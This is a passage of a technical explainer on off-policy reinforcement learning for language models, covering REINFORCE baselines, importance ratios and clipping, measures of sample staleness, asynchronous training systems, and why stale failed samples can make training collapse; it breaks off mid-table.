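# Off-policy reinforcement learning for language models: when stale samples help or hurt, and asymmetric REINFORCE methods

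## Policy gradients, baselines and stale samples

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a language model on scores instead of example texts. The model generates several answers to a prompt, a program scores each one, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The textbook form assumes that the answers come from the exact model being updated. Large training runs seldom meet that assumption. Generating text is slow, so the answers in a batch often come from a copy of the model that is several updates old, and engineers may reuse answers to save computation. Training on answers from any source other than the current model is called off-policy reinforcement learning. Most practitioners have kept it to a minimum. Papers from 2025 and 2026 disagree about how much of that caution was necessary, and several propose treating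 old correct answers differently from old incorrect ones.

### A language model as a policy

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the prompt x and the tokens already there. Multiplying these probabilities along an answer y gives the probability of the whole answer:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · π(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

In RL, a policy assigns a probability to each available action. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) treats a complete answer as one action and omits the prompt from the notation, so π(y) is the probability that the model being trained, called the learner, generates the answer y. A sample, or rollout, is one complete answer with its score.

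The score is the reward, r(y). The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rewards that come from a trained reward model or a judging language model from rewards that a fixed rule computes, such as whether the final number matches the known answer or whether a program passes its unit tests. Most experiments on stale data use rule-based rewards, usually with r = 1 for a correct answer (a success) and r = 0 for an incorrect one (a failure). Training aims to maximise the expected reward, J = Σ π(y) r(y), which for 0/1 rewards is the probability of a correct answer.

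### The REINFORCE update and its baseline

Nobody can sum over all possible answers, so the gradient of J has to come from samples. What makes this possible is the identity ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇log π(y), where ∇ is the derivative with respect to the model's parameters. It gives

∇J = Σ r(y) ∇π(y) = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y)

and the right-hand side is an average over answers from the model itself. So it is enough to generate an answer, compute r(y) ∇log π(y) and move the parameters a little in that direction; on average the move follows the gradient. This is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. The vector ∇log π(y) points in the direction that makes y more probable, and the reward sets how far to go.

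In practice the reward enters with a number V subtracted from it:

(r(y) − V) ∇log π(y)

V is the baseline and r(y) − V is the advantage. The update makes samples with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. When the samples come from π, V does not change the expected update. The part of the expected update that contains V is −V Σ π(y) ∇log π(y), which equals −V Σ ∇π(y) by the identity above. This is −V times the derivative of the total probability, which is zero because the total probability is always 1. V does change how much individual updates vary around their mean, and *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) traces the use of baselines to reduce this variance back to 1991.

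### Why the proof fails for stale samples

The samples may instead come from another distribution μ, the behaviour policy, which is usually an earlier version of the same model. Training is on-policy if μ = π at the moment of the update and off-policy otherwise. In the off-policy case, the term with the baseline becomes −V Σ μ(y) ∇log π(y). Because μ(y) does not cancel the 1/π(y) inside ∇log π(y), the sum no longer reduces to the derivative of 1, and V stays in the expected update. The reward term is also wrong, because the expectation no longer gives ∇J when μ replaces π, as Cao, Yuan and Xie note in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026).

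A model with only two possible answers is enough to see this. Answer C is correct (r = 1), answer W is wrong (r = 0), and the parameters are two numbers, the logits, which a softmax function turns into probabilities. For such a policy the derivative of log π(C) with respect to C's logit is 1 − π(C), and that of log π(W) is −π(C). Suppose the learner now gives C a probability of 0.8, while the older version that generated the samples gave it 0.5. Leaving the learning rate aside, a sample of C moves C's logit by 0.2(1 − V), and a sample of W moves it by (0 − V) × (−0.8) = 0.8V. The expected moves are

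- fresh samples: 0.8 × 0.2(1 − V) + 0.2 × 0.8V = 0.16
- stale samples: 0.5 × 0.2(1 − V) + 0.5 × 0.8V = 0.10 + 0.30V

| Baseline V | Expected step, samples from π | Expected step, samples from μ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.40 |

The average step with fresh samples is 0.16, the true gradient, whatever the baseline V, but with stale samples it depends on V. At V = 0.5, the average reward of the stale samples, the step is 0.25, more than 50% too large, and 0.20 of that comes from pushing down a wrong answer that the learner now generates only 20% of the time. At V = 0.2, the stale step matches the true gradient only because there are two possible answers. Samples of C and W produce the same step at that baseline, so it doesn't matter which policy generated them. With thousands of possible answers, no single baseline has this effect.

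Stale samples can do more harm than in the toy case, where the correct answer gains at every baseline shown and only the step size is off. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, use an example with three answers to show that plain REINFORCE on samples from μ can converge to a suboptimal policy. Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, base a method on the dependence on V by choosing the baseline deliberately.

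### The group mean, and what happens at V = 0

Older methods obtain V from a critic, a second network that predicts the reward. For a language model the critic is typically as large as the policy, which roughly doubles the memory. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), replaced the critic with an average: generate a group of G answers to the same prompt (64 in that work) and use their mean reward as V. GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation:

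Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁ … r_G)) / std(r₁ … r_G)

If 2 of 8 answers are correct, the mean is 0.25, so each success gets 0.75 and each failure −0.25. Dividing by the standard deviation of 0.43 turns these into 1.73 and −0.58. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) derives that when a share p of the group is correct, a success has weight 1 − p and a failure −p before the division. Rare successes on hard prompts and rare failures on easy ones therefore count for a lot. A group whose answers are all correct or all wrong contributes nothing. Another problem with stale samples is that the group mean estimates the average reward of μ instead of the learner's.

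Setting V = 0 instead gives every failure an advantage of exactly zero. What remains is ∇log π(y) for the successes, which is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, training by imitation, on correct answers only. At the other extreme, V = 1, the successes drop out and only the failures count. (These values assume 0/1 rewards. Le Roux and colleagues often work with +1 and −1, where a baseline of 0 keeps the failures and corresponds to V = 0.5 on the 0/1 scale.)

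According to Le Roux and colleagues, dropping the failures keeps training stable because the objective then has an upper bound, but it also keeps the learner closer to μ and, on hard problems where successes are few, wastes most of the computation spent on generating answers. Dropping them matters less when the data is fresh. In the first row of the table, V = 0 gives the same expected step as every other baseline, because raising the probability of C lowers that of W without any sample of W. *DeepSeekMath* reported better results with GRPO than with fine-tuning on fresh correct answers, for a model with 1.3 billion parameters on two benchmarks, and credited the graded and negative weights. But the GRPO run took its rewards from a trained reward model and the fine-tuning run took them from a rule, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the failures.

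### Importance ratios and clipping

The standard correction for samples from the wrong distribution is to multiply each update by the importance ratio, π(y)/μ(y). In the example, the ratio is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for C and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for W. The stale average becomes 0.5 × 1.6 × 0.2(1 − V) + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8V, which is 0.16 whatever V is. For long answers, however, the ratio is a product of hundreds or thousands of per-token ratios, and its high variance becomes a problem. Most implementations instead apply a separate ratio to each token, which Yao and colleagues describe as a biased approximation of the gradient. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) writes GRPO with one ratio for the whole answer, while *DeepSeekMath* writes it with one per token.

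Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, puts a limit on how far the ratio can usefully move, and GRPO took the device over. With ρ for the ratio and A for the advantage, both maximise

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where the clip function replaces any ρ below 1 − ε by 1 − ε and any ρ above 1 + ε by 1 + ε, for a small ε such as 0.2. The gradient of this expression is zero for a success whose ratio already exceeds 1 + ε, and for a failure whose ratio is already below 1 − ε. In both cases the learner has moved the way the reward asks, and clipping stops it from going further. A success with a low ratio or a failure with a high one still counts in full. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) gives the principle in general form: block an update only if it would carry the learner further from μ.

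In the two-answer example, with ε = 0.2 and the group mean as baseline, C has a ratio of 1.6 and a positive advantage, while W has a ratio of 0.4 and a negative advantage. Clipping removes the gradient from both, so the stale batch contributes nothing to the update. Clipping therefore handles very stale samples largely by ignoring them. It also doesn't guarantee that the learner stays near μ. Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* that when the two policies start out equal, every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect, so a single large step can take the learner far from μ. The clipped objective has no term that would bring it back toward μ.

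### Measuring staleness

Authors use the terms on-policy and off-policy differently, and neither term specifies how far apart π and μ are. Yang and colleagues classify PPO and GRPO as on-policy, even though both may take several steps on one batch, because the batch is recent and the policy shifts little during those steps. Ritter and colleagues count the data in most practical pipelines as off-policy. They add that the software that generates answers and the software that computes gradients can assign different probabilities to the same text even when both use the same weights. A sample with no lag may therefore still be slightly off-policy.

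The simplest measure of staleness is the lag, the number of learner updates between generating a sample and training on it. If version 40 of the model generated a sample and the learner trains on it at version 47, the lag is 7. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) defines delay in this way. The synchronisation interval S is the number of updates between two refreshes of the behaviour policy μ. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) holds μ fixed between refreshes and ignores queues, so the lag climbs from 0 to S − 1 and then resets, with an average of (S − 1)/2. At S = 16 the average lag is 7.5, so the same setup will seem staler in a paper that reports the interval than in one that reports the average lag.

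In real systems, new weights can arrive while a long answer is still being generated. Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, therefore measure the lag of each token and take the mean. Suppose version 10 wrote the first half of an answer and version 12 wrote the second half. The learner was at version 12 when the answer was finished and at version 15 when it trained on the answer. The two halves have lags of 5 and 3, so the mean lag is 4, of which 1 accumulated during generation and 3 while the finished answer waited in a queue.

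All these numbers count updates, but updates vary in size. Song and colleagues write the gap between the parameters of π and those of μ as the sum of the steps in between, and each step scales with the learning rate. At the same lag, a run with a tenth of the learning rate has drifted very roughly a tenth as far. The lag of 400 gradient steps that Ritter and colleagues report for their own method is therefore not enough to determine how different the two policies were.

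Measures of distance compare the probabilities directly. The most common is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(μ‖π) = Σ μ(y) log(μ(y)/π(y)), which is zero only if the two policies agree. Its value depends on the order of the policies. In the two-answer example it is 0.22 with natural logarithms, and 0.19 if π and μ are exchanged. It is infinite if π gives zero probability to an answer that μ can generate. Partly for that reason, *Align and Filter* (2026) uses total variation instead of KL. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which is 0.3 in the example and never more than 1. Li and colleagues use a measure that takes less computation, the average absolute change in the log-probability of tokens already generated. They introduced it because a long answer can have a high lag, since it spans several model versions, but little actual drift, since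 the updated model gives its tokens about the same probability as before.

### Three meanings of diversity

Arguments about reusing data often depend on diversity, which can mean different things, including the number of distinct prompts in the training set. Arnal and colleagues explain why prompts are not independent problems for a language model. Training on "Compute 2 + 3" also helps with "Please solve 2 + 3", and without such sharing a handful of samples per prompt would teach the model almost nothing.

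It can also mean the number of distinct samples used in an update. A batch of 1,024 answers may hold 64 answers to each of 16 prompts, 8 answers to each of 128 prompts, or only 256 distinct answers, each repeated four times. Whoever runs the training can set both quantities directly.

Training can change the spread of the policy's answers, even unintentionally. One measure of this spread is entropy, −Σ π(y) log π(y). In the two-answer model, entropy is 0.69 when both answers are equally likely, 0.50 when their probabilities are 80% and 20%, and 0 when one answer is certain. For real models, researchers compute entropy over the next token and average the results, as *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) does. Entropy does not measure correctness, and *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) objects that it does not distinguish a model with many correct strategies from one with many different wrong answers.

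The other usual measure, pass@k, does depend on correctness. It is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A model that solves each of two problems half the time has a pass@1 of 50% and a pass@10 of 99.9%. A model that always solves one problem and never the other also has a pass@1 of 50%, but its pass@10 is still 50%. To estimate pass@k, researchers generate n answers per problem, count the c correct ones, and compute the chance that k answers chosen at random from the n include a correct one, 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

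Expected reward equals pass@1, so the REINFORCE objective does not reward spreading probability across different answers. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) shows formally that the learning signal depends on whether an answer is correct and not on how probability is divided among the correct ones. *UpSkill* (2026) gives the example of a question with a true split of 70% yes and 30% no, where GRPO would drive the model towards answering yes every time. Consistent with this, *DeepSeekMath* (2024) found that RL improved majority-vote accuracy over K answers but not pass@K. The narrowing is not inevitable, though. Ritter and colleagues report that their off-policy method raised pass@k for k from 1 to 256.

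## Why fresh data became the default and what it costs

The preference for fresh samples goes back largely to experiments on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model generates new answers and trains on the reward model's scores. Offline methods save compute by training without generating new answers. The best known, direct preference optimisation (DPO), takes a fixed set of compared pairs and makes the preferred answer in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one. In 2024 several groups tested whether offline training worked equally well, which would have made the extra compute for generating new answers hard to justify.

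### Experiments on preference data

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) compares online and offline training with the same loss function, a close relative of DPO, changing only where the answers came from. Offline runs used a fixed dataset. Online runs used answers from the current model, ranked by a preference model trained on that same dataset, so neither side had extra information about what people prefer. The policies had 770 million parameters, and an 11-billion-parameter model judged their answers in place of people. The online runs reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets and generally did better at the same KL divergence from the starting model. They did so with a single setting, while the offline runs were tuned over learning rates, regularisation strengths and training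 lengths.

The online runs may have done better because they saw a wider range of answers. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs and trained an offline run on them. In their original order, the pairs would have reproduced the online run exactly. Shuffled, they worked little better than the ordinary offline dataset, except on one of the four tasks, where they nearly matched the online run. Better answers did not help either, as pairs from the fully trained online model left the offline policy only slightly above its starting point.

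This is strong evidence against never refreshing the training data, but weak evidence about a lag of a few updates, because a full shuffle can present an answer thousands of updates too late or too early. When Tang and colleagues shuffled only partially, performance stayed constant for a while and then deteriorated sharply.

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, studied much smaller lags. They used 64 samples per update and varied how many the model generated at a time, from 64 to 256. At 256, the learner takes four steps before sampling again, so no sample is more than three updates old. Even these small lags slowed learning and lowered the true reward in one synthetic task, where the reward favoured very short answers that the starting model seldom wrote. When the reward favoured answers of ordinary length, the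 sampling frequency hardly mattered. Freshness therefore seems to matter most when the starting model rarely produces good answers. On real preference data, with a 1.4-billion-parameter model, fresher samples again gave higher reward, both for REINFORCE and for a method that fine-tunes on answers weighted by their reward.

Tajwar and colleagues also tested making several updates on the same sample, and the effect depended on the method. PPO did about as well with eight updates per sample as with one. Best-of-N, which generates several answers and fine-tunes on the best, improved when it used each sample twice but got worse with heavy reuse. They attribute the difference to PPO's clipping, a limit that Best-of-N lacks. Without it, old samples keep pulling the model back towards its earlier behaviour.

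Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested lag most directly in *Asynchronous RLHF*. They trained a 410-million-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts and raised the synchronisation interval S from 1 to 64. Each run had 256 updates, so at S = 64 the model generated new data only four times. PPO worked best at S = 1, was nearly as good at S = 2 and got worse as S rose further. However, all the runs followed the same curve of win rate against KL divergence from the starting model, and the stale ones moved along it more slowly, so staleness seems to have delayed learning more than it damaged the model.

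Of the losses compared, online DPO, which generates two answers, ranks them and applies the DPO loss, was the most robust to stale data and the only one to learn a reasonable amount at S = 64. With a larger policy of 2.8 billion parameters, it ended close to its best result even at S = 64, but a larger reward model brought no such benefit.

Later results are mixed. For online DPO on instruction following, *Humanline* (2025) reports that drawing new samples every 32 steps worked best, and that drawing them at every step did worse. On mathematical reasoning with an 8-billion-parameter model, Li and colleagues found that a higher cap on the lag slowed early learning, most visibly at a cap of 8. Ritter and colleagues matched or beat GRPO on competition maths and code with an off-policy method that needed fewer samples. The 2024 results therefore hold up better as findings about particular losses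 than as a general rule.

### Fresh data and forgetting

Another argument for fresh data is that models trained on it forget less of what they could already do. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on maths, science questions or tool use, either with GRPO or by supervised fine-tuning on answers from an external source. As accuracy on the new task rose, the GRPO models' scores on unrelated benchmarks barely changed, while the fine-tuned models' scores fell considerably. Forgetting tracked the KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured on the new task. A quadratic function of that divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a toy image-classification task and 71% in the language models.

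Unlike supervised fine-tuning, GRPO trains on the model's own answers and learns from failures. To separate the effects of these two differences, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four objectives on the science questions. Models trained using GRPO forgot little, as did those trained using REINFORCE with V = 0, which uses only fresh successes. Models forgot more when trained using supervised fine-tuning or a DPO-like method that learned from external correct and incorrect answers. The source of the answers therefore made a large difference to forgetting, while learning from failures made little, contrary to a concurrent explanation by Lai and colleagues.

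But external answers differ from stale ones, and Shenfeld and colleagues say that they did not study online off-policy algorithms. Two of their controls also suggest that fresh samples aren't necessary to limit forgetting. In the toy task, fine-tuning on labels chosen to keep the model as close as possible to the original caused even less forgetting than RL. Fine-tuning on the outputs of an RL-trained model matched RL's balance of learning and forgetting. These results suggest that training towards a distribution near the original model's protects old abilities, and that sampling from the current model is one way to do this. Answers from a copy a few updates old would probably work nearly as well, though that still needs a direct test.

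### The default in practice

Most practitioners have taken the cautious approach and trained on fresh samples. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes on-policy execution as the default for policy-gradient methods. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes that most open-source versions of GRPO generate new samples for every update. It tests less frequent refreshes with DPO but leaves off-policy GRPO to future work, citing unclear theory. *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) presents a training system designed to overlap generation and training while staying strictly on-policy.

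*Apriel-Reasoner* (Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2026) takes the same view, stating that the effectiveness of RL for language models "hinges on on-policy data" because a small change in the parameters can shift the distribution of answers considerably. The works it cites for the danger of stale data include Tajwar and colleagues, which fits, and Ritter and colleagues, which is odd because that paper's main result is the success of an off-policy method. Yang and colleagues surveyed the field in the same year and found that PPO and GRPO were dominant and that off-policy training with a critic was largely unexplored.

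### What it costs to wait for the longest answer

In a synchronous system, generation and training alternate. The system loads the newest weights, generates every answer in the batch, scores them, updates the model and starts again. No update can begin until the last answer is complete. *AREAL* (Fu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a batch for a reasoning model with 128 prompts and 16 answers to each, and a single answer can run to 32,000 tokens.

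Answer lengths vary widely. A presentation on *AReaL* shows a batch in which most answers take 10 minutes and one takes 2 hours. If every answer has its own processor, the processors that finish in 10 minutes sit idle for the next 110. *Part II*, the report by Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) on the training system ROLL Flash, cites measurements in which generation took over 70% of total training time and the longest answers were more than 20 times the median length. Adding processors lets the system generate more answers at once but hardly speeds up the longest one, because a model generates its tokens one after another and memory bandwidth limits the speed of each step.

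An asynchronous system runs generation and training on separate processors. The generating side starts a new answer whenever a processor becomes free. Once a buffer holds enough finished answers for a batch, the training side takes them, updates the model and sends out the new weights. The 2-hour answer still takes 2 hours, but the training side meanwhile updates the model on other answers, so the model is several versions newer by the time the long answer arrives.

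Lu and colleagues derive upper bounds on the time per update that show how much lag is worth allowing. Let N be the number of samples per update, K the number of processors, g and t the average times to generate a sample and to train on it once, L the longest generation time, and α the largest permitted lag. With the best division of processors between the two jobs, the bounds are

- synchronous: (N/K)(g + t) + L
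- asynchronous: (N/K)(g + t) + L/(α + 1)

The first term is useful work and the second is the time added by the longest answer. Suppose each processor handles four samples per update, with g = 10 minutes, t = 2 minutes and L = 120 minutes. The synchronous bound is 48 + 120 = 168 minutes. Allowing a lag of 1 lowers it to 108 minutes, a lag of 3 to 78 and a lag of 7 to 63. Unlimited lag would lower it to 48. For any values of g, t and L, a lag of 1 halves the second term, and each further update of lag saves less than the one before.

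This agrees with Lu and colleagues' finding that a small permitted lag often gives nearly the full speed-up. Fu and colleagues recommend a generous limit instead, because a few extremely long answers can hold up generation when the limit is tight. The formula is consistent with both, since the best α depends on how large L is relative to everything else.

### Speed-ups and the lag behind them

The systems control lag in different ways. AReaL, by Fu and colleagues, limits how far generation may run ahead of training. With a permitted lag of η, at most η + 1 batches of samples can be in progress or waiting at any time, so η = 0 allows only one batch and makes the system synchronous. Fu and colleagues used η = 4 for code and η = 8 for maths, and trained on each sample only once. ROLL Flash limits lag for each sample separately, comparing the current model version with the one that began the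 answer.

| System | Lag allowed | Reported speed-up over synchronous training |
|---|---|---|
| Noukhovitch and colleagues | 1 update | 1.6× (chatbot), 1.7× (school maths) |
| AReaL, Fu and colleagues | 4 updates (code), 8 (maths) | up to 2.77× |
| ROLL Flash, Lu and colleagues | set for each run | up to 2.24× (verifiable rewards), 2.72× (simulated household tasks), 1.81× (software engineering) |

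All three groups report that asynchronous training matched the final performance of synchronous training. In the chatbot experiment of Noukhovitch and colleagues, which used a model with 8 billion parameters, both versions won 57.2% of comparisons with human-written answers, and the asynchronous one took 38% less time. On school maths problems, a smaller model scored 52.6% after 129 minutes of asynchronous training and 52.2% after 218 minutes of synchronous training. The chatbot experiment better isolates the time saved by asynchrony, because both versions generated text with the same fast software. The maths comparison reused an earlier setup in which the synchronous version generated text with a slower training library, so some of the speedup was not due to asynchrony.

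The figures for AReaL and ROLL Flash are maxima. Both systems also correct for stale samples, so the figures do not show that uncorrected PPO or GRPO would have done as well at the same lag. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) found that training with losses that assume fresh data was stable when the generating processors received new weights every one to four steps.

PipelineRL, the system behind *Apriel-Reasoner*, is designed to keep the lag small without leaving processors idle. It sends new weights to the generating processors while answers are in progress, and the rest of each answer is generated with the updated model. Pardinas and colleagues used half of their 64 processors for generation and half for training, and took about 36 hours to complete the 250 updates that produced their selected model. They call the method "asynchronous on-policy training", although the early part of a long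 answer still comes from older weights.

### Where staleness enters

Even a synchronous system usually produces some stale data. PPO implementations commonly divide a large batch into smaller ones and update on each in turn. The first update uses fresh samples, but the second uses samples from a model one version old. Tajwar et al. and Noukhovitch et al. varied this kind of staleness in their experiments.

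In asynchronous generation, the policy can also be updated while an answer is being written, so several versions may contribute to one answer. Fu and colleagues prove that such an answer still counts as a sample from a single behaviour policy μ, which switches versions at the same points in the text. The importance ratio therefore stays well defined, provided that the system records each token's probability when it generates the token.

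Finished answers then age in the buffer. Their average wait equals the number of answers in the buffer divided by the rate at which the learner removes them (Little's law, from queueing theory). With 2,048 answers waiting and 512 used per update, an answer waits four updates on average. In Li and colleagues' runs, the lag from waiting in the buffer grew whenever generation outpaced training, while the lag from generation stayed fairly stable. The backlog brought no benefit because the learner was already working at full speed.

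The proposed remedy, PACE, discards surplus answers. Deleting the oldest would tilt training towards easy problems, because long answers accumulate more lag and often belong to harder problems. PACE therefore counts waiting time in full but discounts the lag from generation when the text's log-probability has drifted little. In the maths experiments, it matched synchronous training with 47.1% less GPU time.

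GRPO adds its own delay because it needs the mean reward of a group before it can compute any advantage. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that answers that finish early must therefore wait for the slowest one in their group, and they go stale in the meantime.

Sampling settings can also make μ differ from π. Many generation programs can raise or lower the temperature, which flattens or sharpens the distribution over tokens, or exclude unlikely tokens. Unless the learner computes its probabilities with the same settings, the samples come from a distribution other than π, even if the weights are up to date.

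The last source is numerical. Training and generation place different demands on hardware, so most systems use separate software for each. Noukhovitch and colleagues found that a popular generation library was 12 times as fast as a popular training library with a 7-billion-parameter model. But the two programs round and order their calculations differently, which causes the small mismatch in probabilities even when the lag is zero.

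These differences can add up over a long answer. Suppose the log-probabilities of each token differ by 0.001. If the signs are random, the differences typically sum to about 0.1 over 10,000 tokens, and the importance ratio of the whole answer is off by roughly 10%. If the signs are all the same, the sum is 10 and the ratio is off by a factor of about 22,000. Real errors presumably fall between these extremes.

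Mixture-of-experts models have an additional problem. A router in these models sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, and a tiny numerical difference can change which sub-networks receive the token and therefore its probability. *EPIC* (2026) cites 2025 work that stabilises RL for these models by aligning the routers used in training and generation. Pardinas and colleagues, whose model is not a mixture of experts, use 32-bit precision in both training and generation for the final layer, which turns the model's internal state into token scores, and leave the rest in 16-bit.

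## How stale failures make training collapse

Training on stale samples can fail abruptly. The reward rises for tens or hundreds of updates, then drops within a few and doesn't recover. Researchers call this collapse. One cause lies in the objective that REINFORCE maximises when the samples come from an older policy and nothing corrects for their age.

### A term with no upper bound

Suppose a success has a reward of +1, a failure has −1, and there is no baseline. Le Roux and colleagues show that REINFORCE on samples from μ then maximises, on average,

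Σ μ(y) log π(y) over the successes − Σ μ(y) log π(y) over the failures

The first sum has a maximum, which the learner reaches by copying the relative probabilities that μ gives to the successes. The second part has no maximum, because −log π(y) keeps growing as π(y) approaches zero. If μ gave a wrong answer W a probability of 0.5, cutting π(W) from 0.1 to 0.01 adds 1.15 to the failure part of the objective, and every further division by ten adds another 1.15. But the true expected reward soon hardly changes. In the two-answer model it equals 1 − 2π(W), so the first cut raises it by 0.18 and the next by only 0.018.

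The individual updates have the same problem. One sample of W pushes W's logit down by 1 − π(W), which is 0.99 when π(W) = 0.01. A learner that trains on its own samples draws W 1% of the time, so the expected push is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. The older policy draws W half the time, so with its samples the expected push is 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495, fifty times as large.

| π(W) | Expected push, samples from π | Expected push, samples from μ, μ(W) = 0.5 | Stale push relative to fresh |
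|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1× |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 5× |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.495 | 50× |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.4995 | 500× |

The push from fresh samples is π(1 − π), a formula that *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) derives for single tokens. This push shrinks towards zero as π, the learner's probability of giving the answer, approaches zero. The push from stale samples instead grows towards 0.5 and continues until new samples replace them.

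In the two-answer model this does no harm, since all the probability taken from the wrong answer goes to the correct one. But a language model uses the same parameters for every token of every answer. Le Roux and colleagues argue that the unending push drives its logits towards minus infinity and eventually ruins its output.

A baseline can weaken the push. Le Roux and colleagues rewrite the objective in terms of KL divergences and find that a negative baseline adds a pull towards μ, while a positive one adds a push away from it. In general, stability is guaranteed only if the baseline is as low as the worst reward, which is −1 here. But at that value failures contribute nothing to the update, as is also the case at V = 0 with 0/1 rewards.

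Their experiment shows the collapse in a real model, the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's open-weight Llama 3. They used it to generate 16 answers to each of 7,473 school maths questions, then trained it on this fixed set in a single pass, without a baseline or a KL penalty. Accuracy rose at first and then collapsed, although only about a third of the samples were failures. By the end, most of the model's answers lacked the phrase "The answer is", which the grading program needed to find the result. Arnal and colleagues also report collapse when the baseline equals the average reward of the stale samples.

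### Where the displaced probability goes

An update that lowers one token's logit raises all the others. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) shows that each of the other logits rises in proportion to its token's current probability, so the most likely token's logit rises most. Suppose four possible next tokens have probabilities of 80%, 15%, 4% and 1%, and a stale failure contains the 1% token. An update with a step size of 1 changes their logits by +0.80, +0.15, +0.04 and −0.99. The new probabilities are 89%, 8.7%, 2.1% and 0.2%. The 1% token lost less than one percentage point, but the most likely token gained nine, more than eight of which came from the 15% and 4% tokens, which the update did not target.

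Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect. They prove it for logistic regression and find that it is stronger when the punished output is already unlikely, as stale failures typically are. Squeezing helps if the model's most likely output is correct, but if that output is a stock phrase, the model may start to repeat it. Ren and Sutherland offer this as an explanation for the repetition others have seen after DPO on a fixed dataset, where even the preferred answers can become less probable. They caution that the effect is more complicated in practice, because training also pushes some outputs up.

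Malformed output probably has another cause too. Only a few tokens in a wrong answer contain the mistake, but the update lowers the probability of every token, including punctuation and set phrases. Updates on correct answers raise the probability of much of the same ordinary text, so coherent language may depend on the balance between the two kinds of update.

In *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained three models to answer questions by querying a search engine several times. Under standard GRPO, a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed at step 58 of 205. Its outputs turned into mixtures of letters and stray Unicode symbols, then into repetitions of a single word. Negative advantages had outweighed positive ones for almost the entire run, and about 44% of the intermediate steps that GRPO penalised were probably correct. Scaling the positive advantages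 up to match the negative ones, together with two other changes, prevented collapse in all three models. The experiment did not isolate the effect of this rebalancing from that of the other changes, and it did not vary staleness.

In these runs entropy rose before it fell, whereas squeezing alone would lower it from the start. *BAPO* (2025) could explain both changes, because it derives that penalizing likely tokens raises entropy while penalizing unlikely ones lowers it. A stale failure could therefore raise entropy while the learner is still likely to produce it, then lower entropy if the penalty continues after it has become unlikely. The damage may also spread to later tokens in the answer. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) attributes collapse mainly to tokens that follow one the learner has become unlikely to produce.

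### Higher lag and aligned gradients

The unbounded term cannot be the whole explanation, because GRPO also collapses on stale data even with clipping. Clipping should block the fifty-fold push in both PPO and GRPO, since the importance ratio in that example is 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, far below the usual lower limit of 0.8. Multiplying by the ratio without clipping would bring the push back to 0.0099, but noisy ratios can themselves cause collapse.

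In *GAC*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, on competition maths at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, varying only the lag. Training was stable with fresh samples, but it collapsed near step 220 at a lag of 8, near step 150 at a lag of 16 and near step 130 at a lag of 32. None of the collapsed runs recovered.

They also measured the cosine similarity between each gradient and the one before it, which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Aligned steps move the model further, since a hundred of equal length end 100 step lengths from the start, while a hundred mutually perpendicular ones end only 10 away. After the first 50 updates, the cosine with fresh samples stayed within 0.05 of zero in 91% of updates and never exceeded 0.1 in absolute value. With stale samples it rose well before the reward fell, near step 180 at a lag of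 8 and step 80 at a lag of 16.

The remedy, gradient alignment control (GAC), leaves an update unchanged if the absolute value of this cosine is at most 0.05. Between 0.05 and 0.3, it shrinks the part of the gradient that lies along the previous one, and at 0.3 or above it skips the update. The table shows average accuracy over seven maths benchmarks, with a lag of 16 in the two stale columns.

| Model | GRPO, fresh samples | GRPO, stale samples | GAC, stale samples |
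|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 24.9% | 21.4% | 24.9% |
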